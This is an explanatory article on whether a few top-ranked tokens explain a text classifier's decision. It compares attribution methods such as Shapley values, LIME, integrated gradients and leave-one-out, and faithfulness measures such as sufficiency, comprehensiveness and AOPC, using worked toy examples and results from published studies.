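# Do a few top-ranked tokens explain a text classifier's decision?

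## Token attributions and the claim that a few tokens decide

A text classifier assigns each piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review, or hateful or harmless for a comment. Feature attribution methods are used to explain a single decision by scoring every word in the text for its part in the outcome. Software typically shows these scores as coloured highlights. People rarely read all the scores, and instead look at the few brightest words and conclude that the classifier decided because of them. That conclusion is sometimes right, but it combines several claims, and some can be true while others are false.

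### From tokens to a class probability

A classifier reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Mindful Modeler's blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" becomes eight tokens because "Krusty" and "Krab" each split in two. The model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers it learned during training.

The next step varies with the design. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) describes networks in which an encoder processes the embeddings and produces a new vector for each position. That vector also reflects the neighbouring words, so "good" after "not" gets a different vector from "good" on its own. The network takes a weighted sum of these vectors, and a last layer turns the sum into a score for each class. With several classes, a function called softmax usually converts the scores into probabilities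 by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The class with the highest probability is the decision. A large language model is a classifier in the same sense, with the tokens of its vocabulary as the classes. The model in the blog post gives "No" a probability of about 36% as the next token after the question.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of a prediction as a list of numbers that give each input feature's contribution relative to a baseline. The baseline is an input that represents the absence of information, such as an empty text or a row of mask symbols. A token's attribution is positive if the token raised the classifier's score for the chosen class and negative if it lowered that score.

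Attributions depend on the baseline, which is easy to forget. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a toy model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. If the baseline sets both features to 0, each gets half the credit. If the baseline already has the first feature at 1, the second gets all the credit. Both attributions are correct, but they compare the input with different baselines.

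### How the methods compute their scores

The method that needs the least computation uses gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the class output changes as an input number changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every token's embedding. But a token can matter a great deal even when a slight change to its embedding doesn't affect the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature gets a score of zero even though it produced the whole rise.

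Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, repairs this by collecting gradients along the way from the baseline to the actual input. Let $d_i$ be the difference between input number *i* and its baseline value, and let $g_i(t)$ be the gradient for that number at the point a fraction *t* of the way along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The score is

$$d_i \int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt .$$

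In practice, a computer adds up the gradients at 20 to 300 points on the straight line between the baseline and the input. For text, the proposed baseline is an embedding of all zeros, which doesn't correspond to any real sentence. A token's score is the sum of the attributions for the numbers in its embedding.

Leave-one-out, the most direct approach, deletes one token, reruns the classifier and records the change in its output. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Many later uses subtract the new probability of the predicted class from the old one. Scores can be negative, as when one of the 2016 paper's sentiment models did better on "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", a positive review, without the word "skip".

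LIME fits a simple model around a single text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many copies of the text with random words missing and run the classifier on each copy. They then fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, with copies closer to the original counting for more. The linear model's weights are the attributions. The method also limits the number of words to K, first selecting K words and then fitting weights for those alone. Ribeiro and colleagues argue, reasonably, that no user can make sense of hundreds of weights. But because the list is short by choice of K, its length is no evidence that the classifier used only a few words.

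Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Imagine building the text up from the baseline by adding tokens one at a time, and note how much the output changes when a given token arrives. The token's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders of arrival. With *n* tokens and *v(S)* for the output when only the set *S* is present, it is

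$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The number of sets doubles with each extra token and reaches about a million at 20 tokens, so software evaluates only a sample of them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the SHAP family of approximations. One of these, Kernel SHAP, is a LIME-style regression weighted so that its coefficients are Shapley values. Even with sampling, explaining one prediction takes a couple of hundred model calls or more, according to Mindful Modeler.

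Attention weights are different in kind because the network itself uses them, as the weights in the weighted sum described above. Jain and Wallace tested whether these weights measure token importance in recurrent classifiers. Across their text classification tasks, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients ran from 0.08 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one negative film review, the attention fell on "waste". They constructed a different set of weights that put it on "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, concluded more mildly that attention predicts importance, but noisily. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, recount that Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter denied that such results rule attention out as an explanation, and proposed tests for when it can serve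 as one. Tokens can also reach the output by routes other than attention, so a ranking by attention needs checking before anyone treats it as a ranking by influence.

### Which scores add up

Some methods give tokens scores that add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the text and its output for the baseline. Exact Shapley values do this, integrated gradients do it up to numerical error in the integral, and Kernel SHAP imposes it as a constraint on its regression. In Sarpong and Commey's comparison, scores from plain gradients and from methods that hide one part of the input at a time do not in general add up to this difference, and LIME's scores do so only under certain conditions. Lundberg and Lee trace LIME's failure to its default settings, which its designers chose by rule of thumb. Attention weights always sum to 1, so their total carries no information about the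 decision.

If token scores are not additive, the claim that five tokens account for 80% of a decision describes only their share of the scores. Additive scores can still have opposite signs, which complicates the arithmetic. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) object in *What You Read is What You Classify* that many small positive values can overrule one large negative one. For example, fifty tokens at +0.01 outweigh a single token at −0.4, but a list of the ten largest scores by absolute value would not show this.

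### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computes, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often confuse the two, and they use a hypothetical system to show why this is a problem. The system highlights random content words when its classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, because sensible-looking ones signal a correct answer, even though none of them accurately describes how the classifier worked.

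An explanation can also look absurd and be right. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out texts. LIME's top words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. This explanation fits the training data, where 22% of the examples contained "Posting" and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A reader relying on common sense would have blamed LIME, but the problem was in the data and in what the classifier had learned from them.

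Jacovi and Goldberg say that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, including evidence that people have marked as "correct". They also think researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is, for particular models and inputs, rather than give a yes-or-no verdict, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something.

### Three claims about a few tokens

The claim that a few tokens explain a decision may mean that they hold most of the attribution, that the classifier would make the same decision given only those tokens, or that the decision would change if they were removed.

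A finding that a few tokens hold most of the attribution describes only the scores. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), a study of demographic bias in a language model, reports a similar concentration among features inside the network rather than tokens. The top 100 features held 75–85% of the summed absolute attribution in most layers, but only about 30% in the earliest one. The paper interprets the steep start of the attribution curve to mean that a few dozen features account for most of the causal influence. The curve alone cannot establish this without an intervention on the features, and the study did use the top 100 in removal experiments.

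The other two claims are about the classifier's behaviour, so testing them requires running it again on altered text. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes both tests. One keeps only the top-k features and checks whether the model's confidence persists, and the other removes those features and measures how far it drops. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) applies the distinction to six classifiers of hateful or abusive language. For five of them, the word "Muslims" had high sufficiency, meaning that its presence tended to trigger the label even in neutral text. The word "women" had much lower sufficiency. The study separately scores whether a hateful comment would lose its label without the group's name.

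Two toy classifiers show how much the claims can differ. Each outputs 1 for "negative review" if its rule holds and 0 otherwise. The input to each is a review that contains both words in its rule.

| Rule for "negative" | Shapley value of each word | Leave-one-out score of each word | Does one word suffice? | Does the decision fall without one word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" **or** "tedious" | ½ | 0 | yes | no |
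| "not" **and** "funny" | ½ | 1 | no | yes |

In both cases, each of the two words gets half of the Shapley attribution, even though the two rules behave in opposite ways. Leave-one-out does distinguish the rules, but under the "or" rule it gives zero to both of the words that produced the decision. This is due to redundancy, the presence of several tokens any one of which would support the same decision. Redundancy is common in long texts, such as angry reviews, which usually contain more than one complaint.

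*A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026), which studies exploration prospects rather than text, hypothesizes that ideally the top-ranked feature is both the most necessary and the most sufficient, with both qualities declining down the list. Under the "or" rule, no ranking can meet that standard because no single word is necessary.

### Who relies on the list, and what a weak score does to them

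People who debug models want to know what the classifier relies on. Using integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues found that their question classifier treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. For debugging, it is often enough that a token has real influence, even if it is neither sufficient nor necessary for the decision, and a false lead wastes only an afternoon.

Auditors need more than high attributions on a few examples, because reporting that a moderation system penalises the mention of a religious group amounts to claiming that the mention alone is enough. People who rely on a classifier's decision are most at risk from a misleading explanation, because they usually cannot run the classifier again. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor who sees "sneeze" and "headache" listed in favour of flu and "no fatigue" against it, and who uses the list to decide whether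 to trust the diagnosis. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge reading an explanation of a predicted risk of reoffending, and write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for the judge.

Weak scores make such mistakes likely because attribution methods score every token they consider, including those that had no effect. A small score may reflect a slight but real effect, sampling error, or an artifact of the baseline. If the judge treats it as a reason for the decision, the defendant may use an appeal to contest a word that made no difference. The person debugging the classifier may remove a harmless word from the training data and leave the real fault in place.

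It is just as risky to assume that a token with a low score did not matter. *AISA* (2026), a safety framework for highway construction, assigns injury codes to written narratives and computes leave-one-out scores for exploratory use. It interprets a score near zero to mean that the prediction did not depend on that token. This inference fails when tokens are redundant, as the "or" rule shows. An auditor who relied on it could wrongly conclude that a classifier did not use a word that would have triggered the label on its own.

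Common ways of showing the scores hide how much they differ between tokens. For readability, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) marks the top 10% of tokens in its sentiment examples instead of showing the scores. The film reviews in Jain and Wallace's data average 179 tokens, so this method would mark about 18 tokens in an average review. The 18th-ranked token would look the same as the top-ranked one, even if its score were close to zero.

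## Measuring how much the top tokens explain

The three claims about a few tokens need different measurements. A made-up classifier, simple enough to check with a calculator, shows how much those measurements can differ. Its input is the film review "I loved this film and the acting was superb throughout", and each of the ten words counts as one token.

The classifier computes log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to the probability of "negative". Log-odds of $\ell$ correspond to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, so zero means a probability of 0.5, and the classifier labels a review positive if its log-odds are above zero. An empty text gets −2. The classifier adds 4 if the text contains "loved" or "superb", and still only 4 if it contains both. It adds 0.6 for "acting" and 0.2 for "throughout", and the other six words add nothing. The full review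 therefore gets 2.8, a probability of 0.943.

### Attribution share and the effective number of tokens

The Shapley values for this review can be worked out by hand. "Loved" contributes 4 if it is added before "superb" and nothing if it is added after. Each case occurs in half of all orders, so its value is 2. "Superb" also has a value of 2, by the same reasoning. The other two words contribute the same amounts in every order, so their values are 0.6 and 0.2. The four values sum to 4.8, the difference between −2 and 2.8.

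*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) divides each feature's absolute attribution by the sum of all absolute attributions. If token *i* has attribution $a_i$, its share $s_i$ and the attribution share $A_k$ of the top-k tokens $T_k$ are

$$s_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} |a_j|}, \qquad A_k = \sum_{i \in T_k} s_i .$$

"Loved" and "superb" together hold 4 of the 4.8, or 83%.

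This figure depends on the choice of k. The effective number of tokens avoids that choice by summarising the whole list:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2} .$$

If five tokens have equal shares and the rest have none, the result is 5. For the review it is 2.7, so the scores are about as concentrated as if 2.7 words shared them equally. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses the same formula to check how evenly a training method spreads credit over tokens. The 2020 paper and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) use entropy instead, $-\sum s_i \ln s_i$, the latter for token explanations. Raising *e* to the entropy also gives a number of tokens, here 3.1, which is higher because entropy gives small scores more weight.

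A concentrated explanation is easier to read, but it may be wrong. Leave-one-out, measured in probability, assigns 0.042 to "acting", 0.012 to "throughout" and zero to every other word, including the two that made the review positive. "Acting" holds 78% of the attribution and the effective number falls to 1.5, so by both measures this explanation is more concentrated than the Shapley one.

The share also depends on which tokens are counted in the total. *XU-RS* (2026), which attributes a language model's uncertainty to its input, reports the share held by an eight-token clue in a medical question. The clue holds 2.07% of the attribution across all 205 text tokens, and 22.97% across only the 29 tokens of the case description. Its share rises to 52.59% when the reference input is a closely matched prompt, because every token that is identical in both prompts then gets zero. The first two shares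 are both below what eight tokens would hold if every token had the same score (3.9% and 27.6%). A share is hard to interpret without that comparison. In the film review, two of the ten tokens would hold 20% if all scores were equal, so 83% is a real concentration.

### Signs and scales

All the scores in the example are positive, which is rare in practice. Suppose the reviewer had written "this overlong film" and the classifier took off 1.5 for "overlong". The log-odds fall to 1.3, a probability of 0.786, and the new word has a Shapley value of −1.5. "Loved" and "superb" still have 2 each, but there are now three ways to state their share:

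- With absolute values in the denominator, they hold 4 of 6.3, or 63%.
- With positive values only, they hold 4 of 4.8, or 83%. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses this convention for features inside a network.
- With the net sum, they hold 4 of 3.3, or 121%.

When the evidence for and against a decision is balanced, the net sum can be close to zero, which makes shares of it arbitrarily large. Summing only the positive scores hides any evidence against the decision. Summing absolute values avoids both problems but loses the direction of each score, so a list of top tokens should also show the signs. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) keeps the signs by turning negative contributions into negative ratios.

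The top tokens also depend on whether the ranking uses the sign of each score. Ranking by absolute size puts "overlong" third, while ranking by signed score puts "acting" there. The classifier outputs 0.622 when given only "loved", "superb" and "overlong", but 0.931 when "acting" replaces "overlong". Ranking by signed score is therefore the better way to test whether the top tokens are enough for the decision.

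The other choice is the scale on which the method measures the output. Shapley values can divide up the log-odds, the probability or the bare decision (1 for positive, 0 for negative). For the original review, this gives:

| Output | "loved" | "superb" | "acting" | "throughout" | Share of top two | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 83% | 2.7 |
| Probability | 0.374 | 0.374 | 0.057 | 0.018 | 91% | 2.4 |
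| Decision | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 2.0 |

Every row uses the same classifier and text. "Acting" and "throughout" have a smaller share in the probability row because the strong words have usually already pushed the probability close to 1, where it flattens out. Their share in the last row is zero because they can never make the review positive by themselves, and removing them can never make it negative.

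The words rank in the same order here, but the ranking can change depending on which model output is explained. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows a case where the important features rank differently for log-odds than for probability. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) finds that the top feature for a probability may not be the top feature for the accept-or-reject decision.

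The flattening matters most for confident classifiers. In an example from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), losing one cue lowers the log-odds by 1.7, from 4.5 to 2.8, but lowers the probability by only 0.046, from 0.989 to 0.943. The film review starts at log-odds of 2.8, so the same loss would lower its probability by 0.193, from 0.943 to 0.750.

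Delaunay also tested whether the scale matters on six small, real classifiers that return class probabilities without generating text. Shapley estimates did slightly better when they were computed on the same scale used to measure the fall in the classifier's output, whether probability or log-odds, but neither difference was statistically significant. The choice of scale may therefore matter little for ranking tokens in ordinary text, but a reported percentage should always come with its scale.

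### Keeping and removing tokens

The other two claims concern what the classifier does when tokens are kept or removed. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence, define two measures for this. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for the full text, $p(T_k)$ its probability for the top-k tokens alone, and $p(x \setminus T_k)$ its probability for the text without them. Then

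$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(T_k), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus T_k).$$

A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means the probability of the predicted class drops little when the other tokens are removed. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means that probability drops a lot when the top tokens are removed. A leave-one-out score measured in probability is the comprehensiveness of a single token.

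For the film review, with shares taken from the log-odds Shapley values, four choices of words compare as follows:

| Words | Attribution share | Probability if only these stay | Sufficiency | Probability if these go | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "loved" | 42% | 0.881 | 0.062 | 0.943 | 0 |
| "acting" | 13% | 0.198 | 0.745 | 0.900 | 0.042 |
| "loved", "superb" | 83% | 0.881 | 0.062 | 0.231 | 0.711 |
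| "loved", "acting" | 54% | 0.931 | 0.012 | 0.900 | 0.042 |

"Loved" is enough for a positive decision, but removing it changes nothing. "Superb" adds nothing to "loved" when only those two words are kept, but the review turns negative only if both are removed. The last two rows show most clearly why there is no single best list. "Loved" and "acting" preserve the prediction better than "loved" and "superb", despite holding a much smaller share of the attribution. But "loved" and "superb" score far better on comprehensiveness. *MinShap* (2026) makes the corresponding point about choosing variables for a statistical model. A variable can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once the others are known, so taking the variables with the highest values doesn't generally yield the best subset.

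Both measures can be negative. DeYoung and colleagues note that negative comprehensiveness means the classifier became more confident without the supposed evidence, which counts against the explanation. Negative sufficiency is often harmless. In the version with "overlong", sufficiency is −0.095 (0.786 for the full review minus 0.881 for the two strong words alone) because the discarded text contained evidence against the decision.

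Both also require a value for k. DeYoung and colleagues set it to the average length of the evidence that people marked in each dataset, which makes methods comparable but has no connection to how many tokens the classifier uses. Their alternative is to average over several values of k, an idea they took from image classification. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, ranked small squares of an image by relevance, replaced them one after another with random pixels, and recorded the fall in the class score after each step. The average fall is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For one text and *L* removals it is

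$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \bigl[\,p(x) - p(x \setminus T_k)\,\bigr].$$

Removing tokens in the Shapley order ("loved", "superb", "acting", "throughout") lowers the probability by a cumulative 0, 0.711, 0.801 and 0.823. Averaging these with the zero for the untouched text gives an AOPC of 0.467. The leave-one-out order starts with "acting" and "throughout". Even if the tie at zero is broken favourably, so that "loved" and "superb" come next, its AOPC is only 0.198. The Shapley ranking therefore scores higher on AOPC, although leave-one-out scores higher on comprehensiveness at k = 1 (0.042 versus 0).

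The formula has several variants, which give different results for the same ranking. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Delaunay uses the same percentages but rounds up to whole words, drops duplicates and leaves out the untouched text, which gives 0.512 for the film review. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, average over the removal of every token, which gives 0.728. AOPC scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same steps.

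A random ranking is a useful baseline. On film reviews in the ERASER benchmark, LIME beat random scores on both average comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.058) and average sufficiency (0.093 against 0.330), so its top words clearly had something to do with the decisions. On e-SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, attention beat random scores on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but did worse than random on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487). Reporting only comprehensiveness would make attention look modestly successful, while reporting only sufficiency would make it look like a failure. These results are for 2019 classifiers, but the comparison with random scores is just as necessary for newer ones.

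In the made-up classifier, removing a word takes away only what that word contributed. In real classifiers, the gap left by the word also affects the prediction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* shows that masking can itself push predictions towards one class, so every removal score may partly reflect the masking.

### Why redundancy makes the measures disagree

Most of the disagreement in the example arises because "loved" and "superb" are redundant. A second classifier shows this by adding 2 for each of these words separately and treating all other words as before. The full review still scores 2.8 and an empty one −2. The Shapley values are still 2, 2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the attribution share and the effective number don't change either. But "loved" alone now gives a probability of exactly 0.5, which favors neither class, and removing it lowers the probability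 from 0.943 to 0.690. The two classifiers still give identical results when only the two strong words are kept or when both are removed, so only a test that keeps or removes one without the other can distinguish them.

Leave-one-out gives redundant words a score of zero, as the "or" rule showed, because it measures a token's effect only when all the others are present. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, write the Shapley value as a sum in which the leave-one-out score is one term. That term covers the orders in which the token is added last, which make up a tenth of all orders in a ten-token text. "Loved" adds nothing in those orders because "superb" is already present.

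The same thing happens with realistic text. Delaunay gave a triage classifier a note about a man with "sudden facial droop and slurred speech", and the classifier gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care. Removing any single word changed this probability by less than 0.01. The five words with the highest leave-one-out scores were "minutes", "droop", "glasses", "arrived" and "insistence", an explanation that would baffle a doctor. The Shapley estimates ranked "slurred" first and included "sudden" and "droop" in the top five, although "ambulance" came second. In a separate test with planted rules of the form "either this word or that one", the Shapley estimates found the trigger words with a precision of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with about 0.65 for leave-one-out.

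Redundancy also limits how good a removal score can be, whatever the explanation. Edin and colleagues compared two toy models with four inputs each. One model needs either member of a pair of inputs, and the other needs both. They tried every possible order of removal and found that the best achievable comprehensiveness was 0.6 for the "either" model and 0.925 for the "both" model. The best achievable sufficiency, which they measure by removing tokens from the bottom of the ranking upwards, was 0.325 for the "either" model and 0.65 for the "both" model, where lower is better. A low comprehensiveness score may therefore mean that the explanation is poor or that the text contains redundant evidence. LIME's low scores on both measures for film reviews would fit redundant evidence, but the averages alone aren't enough to tell. Edin and colleagues propose normalising AOPC by the best and worst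 scores possible for each text.

It would be convenient if a good enough explanation came out on top by every measure, but Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four inputs in which adding an input never lowers the score. They compare three explanations, each tested by its top two inputs, and the scores below are rescaled so that the full input gets a probability of 1:

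| Top two inputs | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Second and third | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Third and fourth | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The second explanation does best on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. The first does worst on both, even though its scores exactly match the effect of removing each input on its own. Accurate scores for single removals therefore don't guarantee that the top-ranked inputs form a good set.

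Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these measures is correct in general, because someone who lists the top tokens may mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and the measure has to fit the claim. This seems right. In the film review, one token is enough for the decision, two have to be removed before it flips, and those two hold 83% of the attribution in log-odds. Reporting only the 83% would leave out the first two facts, which a reader would most likely want. Checking every set of words is easy for this review, but longer texts need a search for the smallest sets.

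The difference also matters outside text. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, partly to help them improve their next application. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure, developed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, that picks the factors with the largest Shapley contributions. If two of the listed factors are redundant in the way "loved" and "superb" are, an applicant who fixes only the first will be refused again.

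## Finding the smallest set of tokens that keeps or flips the decision

The ten-word film review has 1,024 possible sets of words, so a computer can test them all. A review of 179 tokens, the average in Jain and Wallace's data, has more than $10^{53}$. No computer can test that many, so practical methods remove tokens one at a time and return a small set that may not be the smallest.

### Searching backwards for a sufficient subset

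Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, describe a search for what they call sufficient input subsets. The user picks a threshold $\tau$, and the decision counts as unchanged while the classifier's output is at least $\tau$. The search then goes as follows:

1. Mask each remaining token in turn and run the classifier each time. Permanently mask the token whose absence leaves the output highest. Repeat until no tokens remain, and record the order in which they went.
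2. Starting from the fully masked text, restore tokens in reverse order (the last one to go comes back first) until the output reaches $\tau$. The restored tokens are a sufficient subset.
3. Mask that subset in the original text and repeat the first two steps on what is left. Stop when the remaining text no longer reaches $\tau$.

With a threshold of 0.5, the search on the film review masks the six neutral words and either "loved" or "superb" early, because the output stays at 0.943 without them. If it masks "loved", then "throughout" and "acting" follow, and "superb" is last. Restoring "superb" alone gives 0.881, which is above the threshold, so "superb" is the first sufficient subset. The second round finds "loved". With both words masked, the output is 0.231, so the search ends with two sets of one word each, which accurately describe this classifier.

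With a threshold of 0.92, "superb" alone falls short, so the set becomes "superb" and "acting", at 0.931. The rest of the review reaches only 0.900, so the search stops without listing "loved". "Loved" and "acting" would have worked just as well, but that pair is left out because sets cannot share tokens. Whether "superb" or "loved" appears depends on how the software breaks ties. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that one image network's selected pixels clustered along the bottom border, and traced the pattern to tie-breaking.

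The method masks the whole text before rebuilding, instead of stopping when the output first drops below $\tau$, because the output can rise again as more tokens are masked. Carter and colleagues show an image of a handwritten 9 where stopping at the first drop would have produced a needlessly large set.

The search guarantees that removing any single token from the sufficient subset it finds will drop the output below $\tau$. Suppose the rebuilt set has five tokens. On the way down, the search masked each of those five in turn and kept the four-token set with the highest output. Even that output must have been below $\tau$, or the rebuilding would have stopped at four tokens. A smaller sufficient set may still exist, because the search followed only one path through the possible sets.

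This search takes many more classifier runs than leave-one-out. For a 179-token review, the first round alone takes 179 + 178 + … + 1 = 16,110 runs, compared with 180 for leave-one-out. A graphics processor can run all the candidates for one step together, which reduces the round to 179 successive steps. The 2020 image study introduced a faster version that uses gradients to mask several features at once. Its sets are still sufficient, but they may be larger.

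The extra runs are useful because a token's importance changes as other tokens are removed, while an ordinary attribution ranking is computed once, on the full text. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a question about which company won a free advertisement. The word "advertisement" had the highest leave-one-out score of any word at one step and the lowest after one more deletion.

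### How small the sets were in beer reviews

Carter and colleagues tested the search on beer reviews with an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word. The network predicted each reviewer's rating of the beer's aroma on a scale from 0 to 1, and a prediction of at least 0.85 counted as strongly positive. This threshold is a predicted rating, not 85% confidence in a class.

For comparison, they ranked the words by integrated gradients, LIME and leave-one-out, and restored words from the top of each ranking until the output passed the same threshold. The table gives the share of the text they had to restore with each ranking. The last two columns give the median drop in the output from masking a single word, for words inside the set and for words outside it.

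| Ordering | Median share of text | Worst case | One word inside the set | One word outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | 3.9% | 17.3% | 0.0112 | 0.000015 |
| Leave-one-out | 5.1% | 18.3% | 0.0209 | 0.000019 |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% | 0.0075 | 0.000019 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% | 0.0068 | 0.000019 |

A few percent of the words were enough for a typical strong prediction, whichever method ranked them. The worst cases matter more to someone reading the explanation of a single decision. For at least one review, the network reached the same decision only after nine tenths of the text was restored in the order given by integrated gradients, and a reader couldn't tell this from a list of top words. The network's predictions for appearance and palate showed the same pattern. Backward selection needed a median of 2.6% and 2.4% of the text, respectively, while LIME's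 worst cases were 98.2% and 57.0%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to integrated gradients. Carter and colleagues summed the absolute values of the attributions within each word's embedding, which discards the sign. Words that counted against a good rating could therefore rank near the top, and restoring them would lower the output. A signed ranking might have needed fewer words.

Leave-one-out did surprisingly well on the beer reviews, given how badly it handled the note about the man with slurred speech. This is probably because the reviews had less redundancy. Most had only one or two disjoint sufficient subsets, although one had three.

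For backward selection, the median importance of words inside the sets was about 750 times that of words outside. But masking a typical word inside the sets still lowered the predicted rating by only about a hundredth of the scale, because the rest of the review made up for most of the loss. A word can therefore have a small leave-one-out score and still belong to a set from which no word can be dropped.

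The sets mostly look sensible. Positive ones included "smell amazing wonderful" and "creme brulee brulee", and negative ones included "awful" and "vomit". The sentences that people marked as describing the aroma reproduced the network's prediction less reliably. In one review, the network predicted 0.928 from the full text but only about 0.62 from the marked sentences.

A sufficient subset is also specific to one trained network. Carter and colleagues trained a second network of a different design, with nearly the same accuracy, and found that subsets from one were typically not sufficient for the other. The 2020 image study found this even between two training runs of the same design. One network classified its own selected pixels, 5% of each image, with 94.8% accuracy, while the network from the other run had 25.8% accuracy on the same pixels. An auditor therefore has to search for a new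 subset after every retraining.

### When only one or two words are left

Feng and colleagues ran a similar search, called input reduction, and got much stranger results. Input reduction repeatedly deletes the word with the lowest importance, as estimated from gradients, as long as the prediction stays the same. To find the shortest remainder, they also let the search try deleting other low-scoring words, using up to five candidates at a time.

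The experiments used three tasks. In SQuAD, the model answers a question by picking out a passage from a paragraph. In SNLI, it judges whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. The search shortened only the question or hypothesis, leaving the paragraph, premise or image unchanged.

For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the model had got right, so its accuracy on the shortened versions was perfect by construction. They gave the original and shortened versions to separate groups of crowd workers.

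| Task | Average words left | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 2.27 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.50 (all SNLI) | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| SNLI, neutral | | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, contradiction | | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.1% | 40.6% |

In one SQuAD example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was shortened to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Crowd workers who compared the shortened texts with randomly shortened ones of the same length had no consistent preference.

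One reading is that the model relies on these leftover words, however odd they look, and some of the evidence supports it. The first word removed from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" was "Broncos". The paragraph also said where the other team had practised, so no human could answer without the name, but the model gave the same correct answer with about the same confidence. It had evidently made little use of the name. Feng and colleagues point out that leave-one-out would therefore have been right not to highlight "Broncos", because the fault was in the model.

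Feng and colleagues favour the other reading, that the model is overconfident on fragments. Training rewards confident answers to complete questions and never teaches the model to be unsure about "did". A confident answer to "did" would then reflect how the model handles nonsense and be weak evidence of how it handled the original question.

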